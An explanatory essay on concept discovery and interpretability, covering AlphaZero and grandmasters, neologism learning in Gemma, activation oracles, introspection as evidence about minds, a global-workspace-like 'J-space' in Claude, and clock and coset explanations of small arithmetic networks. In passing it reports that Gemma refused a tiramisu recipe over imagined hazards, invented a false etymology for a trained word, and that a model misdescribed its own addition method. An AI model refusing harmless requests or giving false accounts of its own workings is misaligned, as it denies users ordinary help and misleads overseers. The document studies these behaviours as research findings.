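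The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the players lacked a concept. Strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but reject it because they overlook a move later in the line. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well, since the plan depends on the position of one pawn several moves later. The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023), also mentions players who named AlphaZero's move but did not choose it. Those players must have had the idea for the move, though they may have misjudged when it works.

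The players probably didn't improve by calculating better, because a few examples are unlikely to have that effect on a world champion. If the improvement is real, they learned something about where to look. They can't simply have memorised moves, since the final positions were new. But someone who has a concept should also recognise positions that look similar but call for a different move. The test could not show whether the players did, because the concept applied in every final position.

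So there is some evidence that the players learned a skill, but only weak evidence that they learned an idea anyone could state. A skill may be enough for a player who wants to win more games. An auditor who wants to know why a system acted as it did would need to use the concept in an explanation, which neither the players nor the researchers could yet do. The method also depends on having world-class experts close enough to the program's level to learn from it, and a program whose moves can serve as the correct answers. These conditions are rare outside chess.

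### Giving a language model a new word

Researchers studying a language model can ask it for an explanation. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds an invented word to a model, trains the word to carry a particular meaning, and asks the model what the word means.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add an embedding for a new word. They attach a request containing the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer", to ordinary questions, and supply answers that have the desired quality, such as being only one sentence long. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to make these answers more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the model's usual answers. Since the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

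They tested seven qualities on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. For each one, a stronger model wrote three answers to each of 700 questions, following an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The test used 100 other questions. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that the word closes. For example, Gemma's usual answers had 42.9 sentences on average and the one-sentence examples had 1.2, a gap of 41.7. A word that brought the average down to 7.0 would close 35.9 of that 41.7, or 86%.

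Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and asked it twelve open questions about the word, such as what answers of this type are like. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies to the open questions into one instruction. To check the explanations, the researchers replaced the trained word with the synonym or the instruction and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

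| Quality of the answers | Trained word | Long self-description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Scores above 100% mean the effect was stronger than in the training examples. The trained words worked well for everything except long answers. Gemma could often describe the words too, which is more surprising because the training examples showed the behaviour without describing it. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma mentioned "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt" in one reply.

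### The case of "lack"

In an early, informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to produce one-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", gave a pronunciation, and listed words such as "no", "absence" and "lack". This etymology was made up, but when the researchers followed questions with "Give me a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a lack answer about tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat". "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate and larger model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

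Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on models as the trained word but seem unrelated to it to people. The "only" may be too strong, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. Similarly, "unrivaled" closed 25% of the gap to flattering answers, and asking a person for an unrivaled answer might also bring out superlatives. Not every odd request shortens the answers. "Record", another proposed synonym for the one-sentence word, left the average length at 42.8.

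Gemma's explanation of the word was false, but one of the synonyms it generated was useful. For the word that produced long answers, Gemma generated the plausible synonym "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter, 733 words on average instead of 778. An investigator therefore has to test a self-description, because how sensible it sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

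Some synonyms may also reflect how the training started. Hewitt and colleagues started each new word's embedding from that of an unrelated word, using "accurate" for the three words about length and "single" for the other four. After training, Gemma's synonyms for the short-answer word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. For the word that produced wrong answers, it gave "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", which are much closer to "single" than to "wrong". A researcher who didn't know the starting word could easily mistake its influence for a discovery about the model.

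Plug-in evaluation catches explanations that have no effect, but it can pass inaccurate ones. The training examples for wrong answers came from a request for factual errors or fatal flaws. The long self-description was instead an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It scored 127%, presumably because a random string is a very wrong answer. A model that confidently states a false date and one that types gibberish get similar scores, although they are behaving differently. The test compares behaviours only on the quality researchers measure, so it is weakest when they don't know what to measure.

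The long descriptions also contain some outside help. When Gemma answered questions about the word that made it say "like", its replies were full of "like", and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up on this habit as well as on what Gemma wrote about it. The 83% average therefore measures what two models can work out together from descriptions and behaviour, not how well one model can describe itself.

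### Words for concepts that nobody chose

The researchers picked all seven qualities and wrote the instructions for them. The method has therefore shown that a new word can stand for a concept people already have, and that a model can often give useful information about it, but it has not yet discovered an unknown concept.

Two experiments come closer. In one, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on answers to which Gemini, the stronger model, assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. They could state this criterion exactly but could not say in advance what such answers would look like. Gemma produced a more probable answer 67% of the time when asked with the trained word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. They trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. Requests for all three qualities scored 0.48 with the words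 and 0.39 with examples, on an average that penalises failure on any one. So the new words can combine, as Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had hoped.

In the other experiment, from their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma answer each question several times and grade its own answers. They then trained a word on the difference between the best and the worst. Gemma's average grade for its own answers was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for ones that were "extremely not" good. In the second case, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, saying that hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest grades, and the word revealed this preference. This is a finding about the model, but it supplies a missing answer rather than a missing concept, because refusal is already a familiar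 idea.

A researcher could apply the same procedure to a sparse autoencoder unit that nobody can describe, by training a word on texts that strongly activate the unit and then asking the model about the word. The answers might be partly invented, but they would still give the researcher hypotheses to test.

### Describing activations in ordinary language

Asking a model about a word shows how the word affects the model's behaviour. A more direct approach is to train a model to describe activations. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues published work on activation oracles, which are language models that receive another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in English. The oracles are trained on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model was following or which words came next in its text. After this training,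 they could also recover some information that was in the other model but not in the text it was reading, such as facts the researchers had added to that model by further training.

This is far more flexible than a probe, but an oracle's answers need at least as much checking, because a fluent description may be as fictitious as Gemma's Ancient Greek. An investigator would most want a description when nobody knows the right answer, but as with the belief experiments, checking is easy only when the researchers already know it.

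An oracle for Green's computer could in principle describe a hash table without using the words "bucket" or "hash". The obstacle is its training, because people can write correct answers only about concepts they have. The oracle therefore learns to match activations with familiar descriptions. Like the tools for program memory, it could then report addresses and linked records correctly and still miss the rule that puts two keys in the same bucket.

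An oracle might still combine familiar words into a description it was never taught. Researchers could test this by removing every mention of a known concept from an oracle's training data and then giving it activations that depend on that concept. If a person unfamiliar with the concept could use the oracle's description to predict what the system does next, researchers would have some reason to trust the method for concepts nobody has yet.

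## Studying one's own thinking to find concepts about minds

Benson-Tilsen devised the alien computer as an analogy for a problem about minds. Nobody clearly understands what he calls the core structure of mind, which would explain, for example, how people change their own ways of thinking and why they keep caring about things when their picture of the world changes. He advises Green to program a computer to do something demanding. The equivalent for minds is to think about demanding things, observe that thinking, and alter it on purpose.

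### Why start with thought instead of the brain

The strongest form of the claim is that our own thinking, beginning with the language we think in, is the only source of real data about how minds work. Benson-Tilsen considers neuroscience worthwhile if researchers keep the larger goal in view, but he denies that electrical or anatomical recordings are a good source of the concepts people lack.

Benson-Tilsen's argument starts from the level at which a phenomenon is organised. An operating system, for example, shares a computer's processor among programs and controls which memory each may use. Its code contains instructions for doing these things, but a record of the memory cells changing, however complete, shows only the effects of those instructions, mixed with the effects of everything else. He thinks brain recordings have the same drawback. Any difference between two thoughts goes with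 some difference in the neurons, but the recording is arranged by cell, not by the distinctions the mind uses.

People have access to their thoughts at the level of those distinctions. Someone who imagines a stream can say where the water goes and how it sounds, then imagine a rock in its way and see what the water does. Benson-Tilsen says the thought experiment artificially prevents the explorer from using the alien computer normally. An explorer who could use the computer should do so, and people studying minds can use their own.

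Studying one's own thinking requires changing it as well as watching it, because much about human minds never varies on its own. If a part of thinking is always present, nobody can tell what would go wrong without it. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a car, whose parts make more sense after someone has swapped them for different ones. A person who pictures every problem, for instance, might try solving some in words alone and see which become harder. He calls this using ourselves as a model organism, as biologists use fruit flies.

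He thinks few people have done this well. In his view, phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, had little success in the past century and lacked a scientific attitude. Psychologists gave up on introspection because it "isn't objective", and Buddhism removes the motivation for it. He says George Lakoff, Douglas Hofstadter and Eliezer Yudkowsky have come closer to what he wants.

### Treating a belief about space as data

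Benson-Tilsen also thinks that much of metaphysics is a study of one's own thinking, though metaphysicians seldom realise it. His example is the claim that space is necessarily infinite because being spatial means extending in the same way in every direction.

This is a bad argument about the universe. Mathematicians can describe finite spaces that have no edge. In one of them, a rocket flying straight ahead for long enough would return to its starting point from the other side. In another, a person looking out from a balcony would see themselves in the distance. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone whether our universe is like this.

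Benson-Tilsen therefore puts the sentence in special quotation marks. It then means roughly that when he thinks about space in a certain natural way, and separately from everything else he knows, he finds himself believing that space must be infinite. This is a fact about a mind, so it remains true whatever the shape of the universe. The belief also persists, in that even people who know about the finite spaces tend to imagine them inside a larger, infinite one.

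The next step is to explain the belief. Benson-Tilsen suggests that people start with the space around their bodies and their experience of moving from place to place, then extend both without limit. Similarly, a child learns to count, finds that another number always follows, and later treats "all the numbers" as a single thing. If both explanations are right, the mind has a general way of turning a repeatable step into a completed whole. Studying one's own thinking might then produce a new concept about minds, by asking what that operation consists of and where else it occurs. Benson-Tilsen offers the explanation as an illustration and doesn't claim to have shown that it is right.

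A commenter objected that such exercises never lead to the precise definitions mathematicians use for infinite spaces. Benson-Tilsen replied that the question is whether they are the quickest way to start towards those definitions, and conjectured that they are. The commenter answered that, if so, Leonhard Euler would not have had to invent topology, the mathematics of such spaces, in the 1700s. The history partly supports both. People had thought about space for thousands of years without arriving at topology, so the route is not reliably quick, but Euler reached his ideas by reasoning rather than measurement.

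### The exchange with Steven Byrnes

Steven Byrnes, who develops theories of how the brain works, was the commenter who pointed out how much Darwin owed to earlier naturalists. He joined the discussion when Benson-Tilsen said that studying how people parse sentences is interesting but not a good way to reach the core of how minds work. Byrnes asked why, because he had read a fair amount of linguistics and found it full of ideas that apply well beyond language.

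Benson-Tilsen answered that he distrusts "legible" phenomena, meaning ones people can easily describe and relate to familiar things. If the core of a subject is alien to us, whatever we can easily describe is probably some distance from it. He compared this to studying a Python program through its bytecode, the low-level instructions Python compiles it into. The bytecode reveals a lot about programs in general, but it reveals the ideas specific to this program only indirectly.

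Benson-Tilsen argued that language has the same problem. The rules about which sounds may follow one another mostly reflect how mouths and ears work, and a theory of how "assassin" and "assassinate" are related in the mind would mostly be about how people find words quickly. He wants to understand an earlier process, which he describes as people automatically building and rebuilding concepts for the purposes of life and play.

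Byrnes agreed that it is much easier to get from a theory to the phenomena than the other way round. Any competent scientist can now use evolution to explain finch beaks, but it took Darwin to infer evolution from them. Byrnes added that how useful a piece of data is depends on the theory one already has. In 2021 he spent a day reading about schizophrenia, could not make sense of it, and gave up. A year later, with a better theory of the brain, he spent another day on it and found that it fitted the theory and made it more detailed. The same thing happened again in 2023.

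Byrnes's other example is Einstein. Byrnes thinks Mercury's odd orbit would have been no help in 1907, when Einstein began looking for a theory of gravity, but was probably moderately useful once Einstein had a prototype. Einstein got far more from noticing that a uniform gravitational field seems a lot like uniform acceleration, a similarity that few other physicists would have picked out as important.

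Byrnes saw no reason why easily described phenomena should be worse than others. He thought someone starting on a theory of motivation surely needs to keep in mind that a person who feels cold may go upstairs for a sweater. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but said the theorist should soon notice that many of the motives that shape the world are less tidy, such as religious belief, curiosity and resentment, and that theories built on examples like the sweater tend to describe these badly. He also said that people choose phenomena because they are easy to describe, which makes them less likely to choose the most central ones, and that data can't guarantee that anyone will construct the necessary ideas.

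Byrnes concluded that they were emphasising different truths. Half-processed findings are useful ingredients for a theory, but collecting them doesn't build the theory and can give a false sense of progress. They still disagreed about how to spend effort. Benson-Tilsen accepted that studying whatever is easiest to see may be the only strategy known to work in science, but considered it too slow for a plan with a 30-year deadline. He would like 50–80% of effort to go into questioning basic assumptions and theorising from one's own thinking, up from 0–2%.

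This advice depends on how fast the two approaches produce good concepts, but the exchange contains no evidence about that, and nobody has compared them. An approach with few successes so far might be neglected or unproductive. Einstein's observation about gravity supports both men, because it is easy to describe, as Byrnes would expect, but its value came from Einstein's thinking about it. The schizophrenia example suggests a more practical step, that an investigator who gains a new concept should go back to data that once seemed useless.

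### What people get wrong about their own minds

All this assumes that people can observe their thinking accurately. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) accept that human introspection is genuine, but consider it largely limited to slow, step-by-step computations. For other computations, people often invent explanations of what their minds are doing.

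Petter Johansson and colleagues described choice blindness in 2005. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and an experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Many didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had not made. A person's report can also fail to describe the information that guides their movements. A disc looks smaller when larger discs surround it, but a hand reaching for it may still open to the correct width.

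These findings cast more doubt on people's explanations of their thoughts than on their simple reports of them. Someone who says that space seems as if it must be infinite is probably right that it seems so. That the feeling comes from extending local experience is a hypothesis, which the person is no better placed than anyone else to confirm. Benson-Tilsen uses quotation marks to treat the belief this way, so the method doesn't require people to be right about the causes of their thoughts.

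A bigger difficulty is that the process he hopes to find, which builds and rebuilds concepts, is automatic by his own description, and introspection works worst on automatic processes. Changing one's thinking on purpose helps to some extent, because a person can measure whether a problem takes longer in words than in pictures without trusting any feeling about why. But people can change only what they can control, and a process that runs automatically in everyone is hard to switch off.

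### Global workspace theory

Even accurate concepts about human minds might not fit artificial ones. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars set out in 1988, is a relevant case. It holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a workspace that all of them can read. People can then talk about this information, keep it in mind and use it for whatever they are doing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping, which people have access to, with the brain's adjustments to their posture, which they don't.

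Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory further, describe two of its main predictions. The workspace should have a limited capacity, which would explain why people busy with one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit. Information should also enter it abruptly. A stimulus at the very edge of visibility sometimes sets off widespread brain activity after about a quarter of a second, and sometimes the brain's response dies away. Researchers call this abrupt change ignition.

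The theory relies on self-report, since researchers usually find out what a person was aware of by asking. But it combines these reports with brain recordings and measurements of behaviour. Its success would support using people's access to their own minds as one source of evidence, but would not support Benson-Tilsen's stronger claim that it is the only real source.

### Signs of a workspace in language models

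In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Anthropic's Claude models have something like this workspace. They looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is based on the average

J = E[∂h′/∂h].

h is the list of activations at an intermediate layer, and h′ is the list at the final layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction is how much each number in h′ changes when each number in h changes slightly. E is the average over token positions and 1,000 texts, which separates a general tendency to say a word from the effects of one text.

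Combining J with the table the model uses to turn its final activations into words gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The lens ranks the tokens by how strongly their directions appear in the current activations. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for whatever a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can express together.

The words that rank highest are often neither in the text nor in the answer. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

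They also split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped each separately.

| | Naming an item the model was thinking of | Answering a question with a hidden step |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the representation inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Swap of the part inside succeeds | 59% | 61% |
| Swap of the part outside succeeds | 5% | 28% |
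| The same, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A small part of the representation has most of the effect on what the model reports and concludes, but other computations do not depend on it. When Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its representation, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also break lines at roughly the right length without any sign of the character count in the J-space, though the count appeared there when a question required it.

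Removing the ten most active directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero. It barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it then had less to keep in the workspace.

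### Whether the theory guided the search

Gurnee and colleagues searched only for representations that the model could put into words, and were surprised that it also used these for reasoning and other tasks. The criterion came from psychology, where being able to report something is the usual sign of being aware of it. They write that they designed their experiments to test the predictions of global workspace theory. The theory therefore influenced what they looked for and which tests they ran next, but it didn't specify where in the network to look.

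Some predictions more convincingly came before the results. Dehaene and Naccache read an early version of the paper and objected that it had not demonstrated ignition. They proposed giving the model inputs of varying strength and checking whether its representation changed abruptly. The final version includes a similar test, which blends the input representations of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations follow the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stay close to those for one country or the other, and switch sharply between the two as the proportions change.

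Another test was based on psychology experiments that ask people to avoid an obvious response, and few people would have thought of it without knowing that research. Claude read a text that hinted at France without naming it, then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier part of the workspace hardly affected how well Claude could name France, but Claude wrongly named France about five times as often when it had to name a different country.

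Still, one can reach the basic idea without a theory of consciousness. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that a model working out (3 + 4) × 2 has to store 7 somewhere, and that a shared format is efficient if many of its circuits use the same intermediate results. He already suspected that models had such a working memory. He grants that the workspace idea seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into an after-the-fact analysis. The logit lens, an older tool without the averaging step, also picks up much of the same structure.

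Nanda says he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though several of the tests gave weak results or failed. Swaps worked for words in other languages, but tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in his setup or because the model is weaker. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so the "spider" direction may work partly because it contains a little of the answer "8". On Claude, swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation for Claude.

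It is also unclear whether the representations form a single workspace. In the same set of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that models have some representations that they can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form one system, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what its contents affect. The lens selects directions that influence the output, so we should expect those directions to have large effects even if each works through a separate mechanism. No one has shown, either, that the rest of the network consists of the separate specialised processors that the theory describes.

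### What carries over from people to machines

Some things people notice about their own thinking seem to apply to language models too. Anyone who tries not to think of a white bear will probably think of one. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to ignore a topic while copying an unrelated sentence, the topic appeared in the J-space more often than when they gave no instruction, though much less often than when they told Claude to think about it. But simply mentioning the topic could bring it up almost as strongly as telling Claude to concentrate on it, so part of the effect may come from the word being in the prompt.

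Other parts of human experience would be misleading as guides to a model. People can hold only about three or four things in mind, and lose them within seconds. Claude has about 25 lens directions active at once, although several may belong to one idea, and it can look back at its earlier activations, which do not fade. People also think partly in images, whereas the lens finds only words. A model's description of its own methods can also be as unreliable as a person's. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by the same Anthropic group, in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

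Studying models may provide the variation that Benson-Tilsen wants and that people can rarely produce in themselves. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping the contents of a workspace as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". Models also differ from one another in ways that people rarely do. Gurnee and colleagues found a working J-space but no consistent point of view in a model trained only to predict text. The assistant's point of view appeared after further training. In people, awareness without a sense of self occurs only briefly, for example under some drugs, and researchers know of it only from later reports. A person studying their own mind could easily mistake awareness and a sense of self for one thing.

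The most serious limit for an investigator who lacks a concept is that the lens can only output single tokens, so a concept spread over several words appears in pieces, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they can't make sense of the top words at some positions. These words might be noise, or they might reflect concepts without a one-token name or real content that the researchers fail to recognise.

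A preliminary finding by Nanda and two students shows how much the lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and four of these, meaning roughly "what does this mean" or "this sentence", ranked high at the end of ambiguous lines such as crossword clues. Given the remark "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the four tokens, one reply listed the health benefits of eggs instead. They picked these replies as illustrations, but the intervention also made Qwen recognise puns, rhymes and wordplay less often across 50 replies to each of six prompts. Nanda suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens can't show because no single token names them.

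## Testing a proposed concept

Suppose Green's search suggests an idea such as "the key determines where the program puts the item". Predicting the memory well would be some evidence for this idea but, as with the simulated calculator, would not show that Green understands the program. Benson-Tilsen lists three other signs of understanding. Someone who understands hash tables can build one without the recordings, use the idea in another setting, and explain it in a few paragraphs that let another person predict what the program does.

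### Three signs as three tests

Each sign becomes a test once we specify what would count as failing. To test rebuilding, Green could put the recordings away and write a program that looks up the name for a given number in a table of a million names. Green fails if the program works only with values copied from the recordings, or if lookups become much slower as the table grows.

To test the idea in another setting, someone could give Green the memory of ten unfamiliar programs, five with hash tables and five with sorted lists. The hash tables should differ from the original in size and hash function, so that a program trained to forecast the original memory would be useless on them. If Green identifies only about five of the ten correctly, the idea probably depended on the details of one machine.

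For the last test, Green writes a page explaining the idea. One group of strangers reads it, while another spends the same time looking at raw examples. Both groups then predict which new items will share a bucket. If the readers do no better than the other group, Green has not conveyed a concept. The chess experiment with grandmasters had no such comparison group.

Green could pass all three tests with the wrong concept. Someone who invents the sorted list can build one, recognise one elsewhere and explain it in a paragraph, even if the mystery computer uses a hash table. Passing the tests shows that a person has a usable idea, but only evidence from the computer can establish whether the idea describes it. Small networks trained on arithmetic are good cases for studying both whether a concept is usable and whether it describes the system, because researchers know the task completely and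 can inspect every weight.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. With modulus 5, the sum of 3 and 4 is 2. The network used modulus 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised the answers for those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training pairs to get nearly all the others right.

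The procedure found in the trained network uses trigonometry. With modulus 5, for example, the numbers 0 to 4 can be placed 72° apart around a circle, so that 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°. Because a full turn returns to the same point, 504° is the same position as 144°, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 3 + 4 is divided by 5.

The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

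cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 216° and 288°, the cosine of the sum is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81. The sine is 0.59, which puts the point at 144°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point, which is always 1 for the correct answer.

One can also place consecutive numbers 144° apart, in the order 0, 3, 1, 4, 2 around the circle, and add the scores from both circles.

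| Possible answer to 3 + 4 | Score with steps of 72° | Score with steps of 144° | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

A second circle helps because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is far off on the other. The second circle matters more when the modulus is large. On a single circle of 113 numbers, the two answers next to the correct one score 0.998, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this makes the method imprecise. The transformer used five circles, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn.

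Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this explanation. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed just one of these step sizes. Five cosines, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with those cosines reduced the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, to about a fifth of its original value. Deleting any one of the five step sizes from the scores did substantial harm, while deleting other step sizes did none.

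The explanation also does well on Benson-Tilsen's tests. The table above is a rebuilt version for modulus 5 that contains nothing copied from the network. A reader who has followed it can also make a new prediction. Suppose someone damages the network so that only the circle with steps of 14/113 remains. Eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on this circle. The damaged network should have trouble telling 20 from 28, but not 20 from 21. If it confused 20 and 21 instead, that would be evidence against the explanation.

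*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a diffusion model, a type of network that produces images by removing noise. The model was trained to answer modular arithmetic problems with pictures of numbers.

But not every network that adds does it this way. A summary on the website of IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes some networks that use the clock method and others that use a less intuitive procedure called "Pizza". *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that the two are closely related, because the shapes in the Pizza networks' activations are flattened versions of a shape that other networks learn. A correct description of how one network adds may still be wrong for another.

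### Explaining permutations with a triangle

Researchers disagreed more sharply about networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging things, and three cards in a row have six. One leaves the cards alone, three swap two cards, and two shift every card one place left or right, with the end card moving to the other end. Doing any two of these permutations in succession gives one of the six, and each can be undone by one of the six. A set of operations with these properties is a group. Addition with a fixed modulus also forms a group, but unlike addition, permutations can give a different result when done in a different order.

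In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of permutations of five objects. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. The paper explains the networks using representation theory, which translates the members of a group (here the permutations) into square matrices, tables of numbers that each describe a movement in space.

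An equilateral triangle with corners labelled 1, 2 and 3 illustrates this for three cards. Each permutation of the labels corresponds to a movement that fits the triangle back into its own outline. Leaving the cards in place corresponds to leaving the triangle in place, swapping two cards corresponds to a reflection, and cycling all three corresponds to a rotation by 120° or 240°. A 2 × 2 matrix describes each movement, and multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for doing both movements in turn. An assignment of matrices to permutations with this property is called a representation. It is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller independent ones. A simpler representation assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

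According to Chughtai and his co-authors, the network translates both permutations into matrices and multiplies them. To check a possible answer, it undoes that answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix, a sum called the trace. If the answer is correct, undoing it leaves the triangle where it started, and the trace is 2. If the triangle is left turned, the trace is −1, and if it is left reflected, the trace is 0. Adding the scores from the +1 and −1 representation to these traces gives the correct answer a total of 3, two wrong answers 0 and the other three −1.

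The circle method for addition is a special case, because the matrix for a turn by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ. So an explanation first developed for one task also applied to another that looks quite different.

The main network for five objects used the +1 and −1 representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, which corresponds to the triangle. Chughtai and colleagues found that these two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. The weights that translate the inputs could have used 120 independent directions but used only 17, which is the total number of entries in one matrix of each kind (4 × 4 + 1 × 1). When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts that matched only one input made no difference.

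The researchers did not show in detail how neurons, which only add up inputs and cut off negative totals, can multiply matrices. The matrix product accounted for only 11% of the variation in the neurons that used the standard representation.

### Explaining the same networks with cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached what they describe as "completely different conclusions". Their explanation starts from subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. Suppose there are three cards, with the ace in place 1. The two permutations that leave the ace there form a subgroup, because doing one after the other also leaves it there. Following each of these with the same further permutation gives a coset, such as the two permutations that move the ace to place 2. The six permutations thus fall into three pairs,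 according to where the ace goes. Sorting them instead by which place supplies the card that ends up in place 3 gives three cosets of another subgroup.

Suppose a neuron has to help determine whether two permutations in a row bring the ace from place 1 to place 3. It matters only where the first permutation puts the ace, and from which place the second permutation fills place 3. The ace arrives exactly when these are the same place. The neuron can check this by giving each place a number and adding two inputs with opposite signs:

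| | Ace goes to place 1 (−2) | Ace goes to place 2 (0) | Ace goes to place 3 (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place 3 is filled from place 1 (+2) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Place 3 is filled from place 2 (0) | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Place 3 is filled from place 3 (−2) | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The total is zero only when the places match. Because a neuron also outputs zero when its total is negative, the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the ace is not in place 3. With enough of these checks on where each object goes, the network can rule out every wrong answer. For five objects there are 25 checks, one for each combination of object and place.

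Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They also intervened in the network to test their proposed properties. After comparing their results with the earlier ones, they concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in a setting this simple.

### Why both explanations seemed right

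*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) showed that both teams had described real properties of the same weights. If the triangle is drawn upright with sides 4 units long, its corners are 2 units to the right of the centre line, on the line, and 2 units to the left. These positions are the numbers 2, 0 and −2 in the coset neuron. The neuron's input is the horizontal position of one corner after the triangle has moved. This position comes from the triangle representation, and it is also the same for both permutations in a coset.

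In the new explanation, the network learns a set of points that the representation moves onto one another, and each neuron compares the positions of two of them along a fixed line. For five objects, the simplest such set is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Wu and his co-authors found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on permutations of four objects.

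An explanation deserves extra credit when it accounts for a fact it was not built to explain, and this one also solved a puzzle from the earlier work. Networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations for five objects much more often than the other. The smallest set of points has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one. The network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, including each point paired with itself, so the common representation takes 25 neurons and the rare one takes 100.

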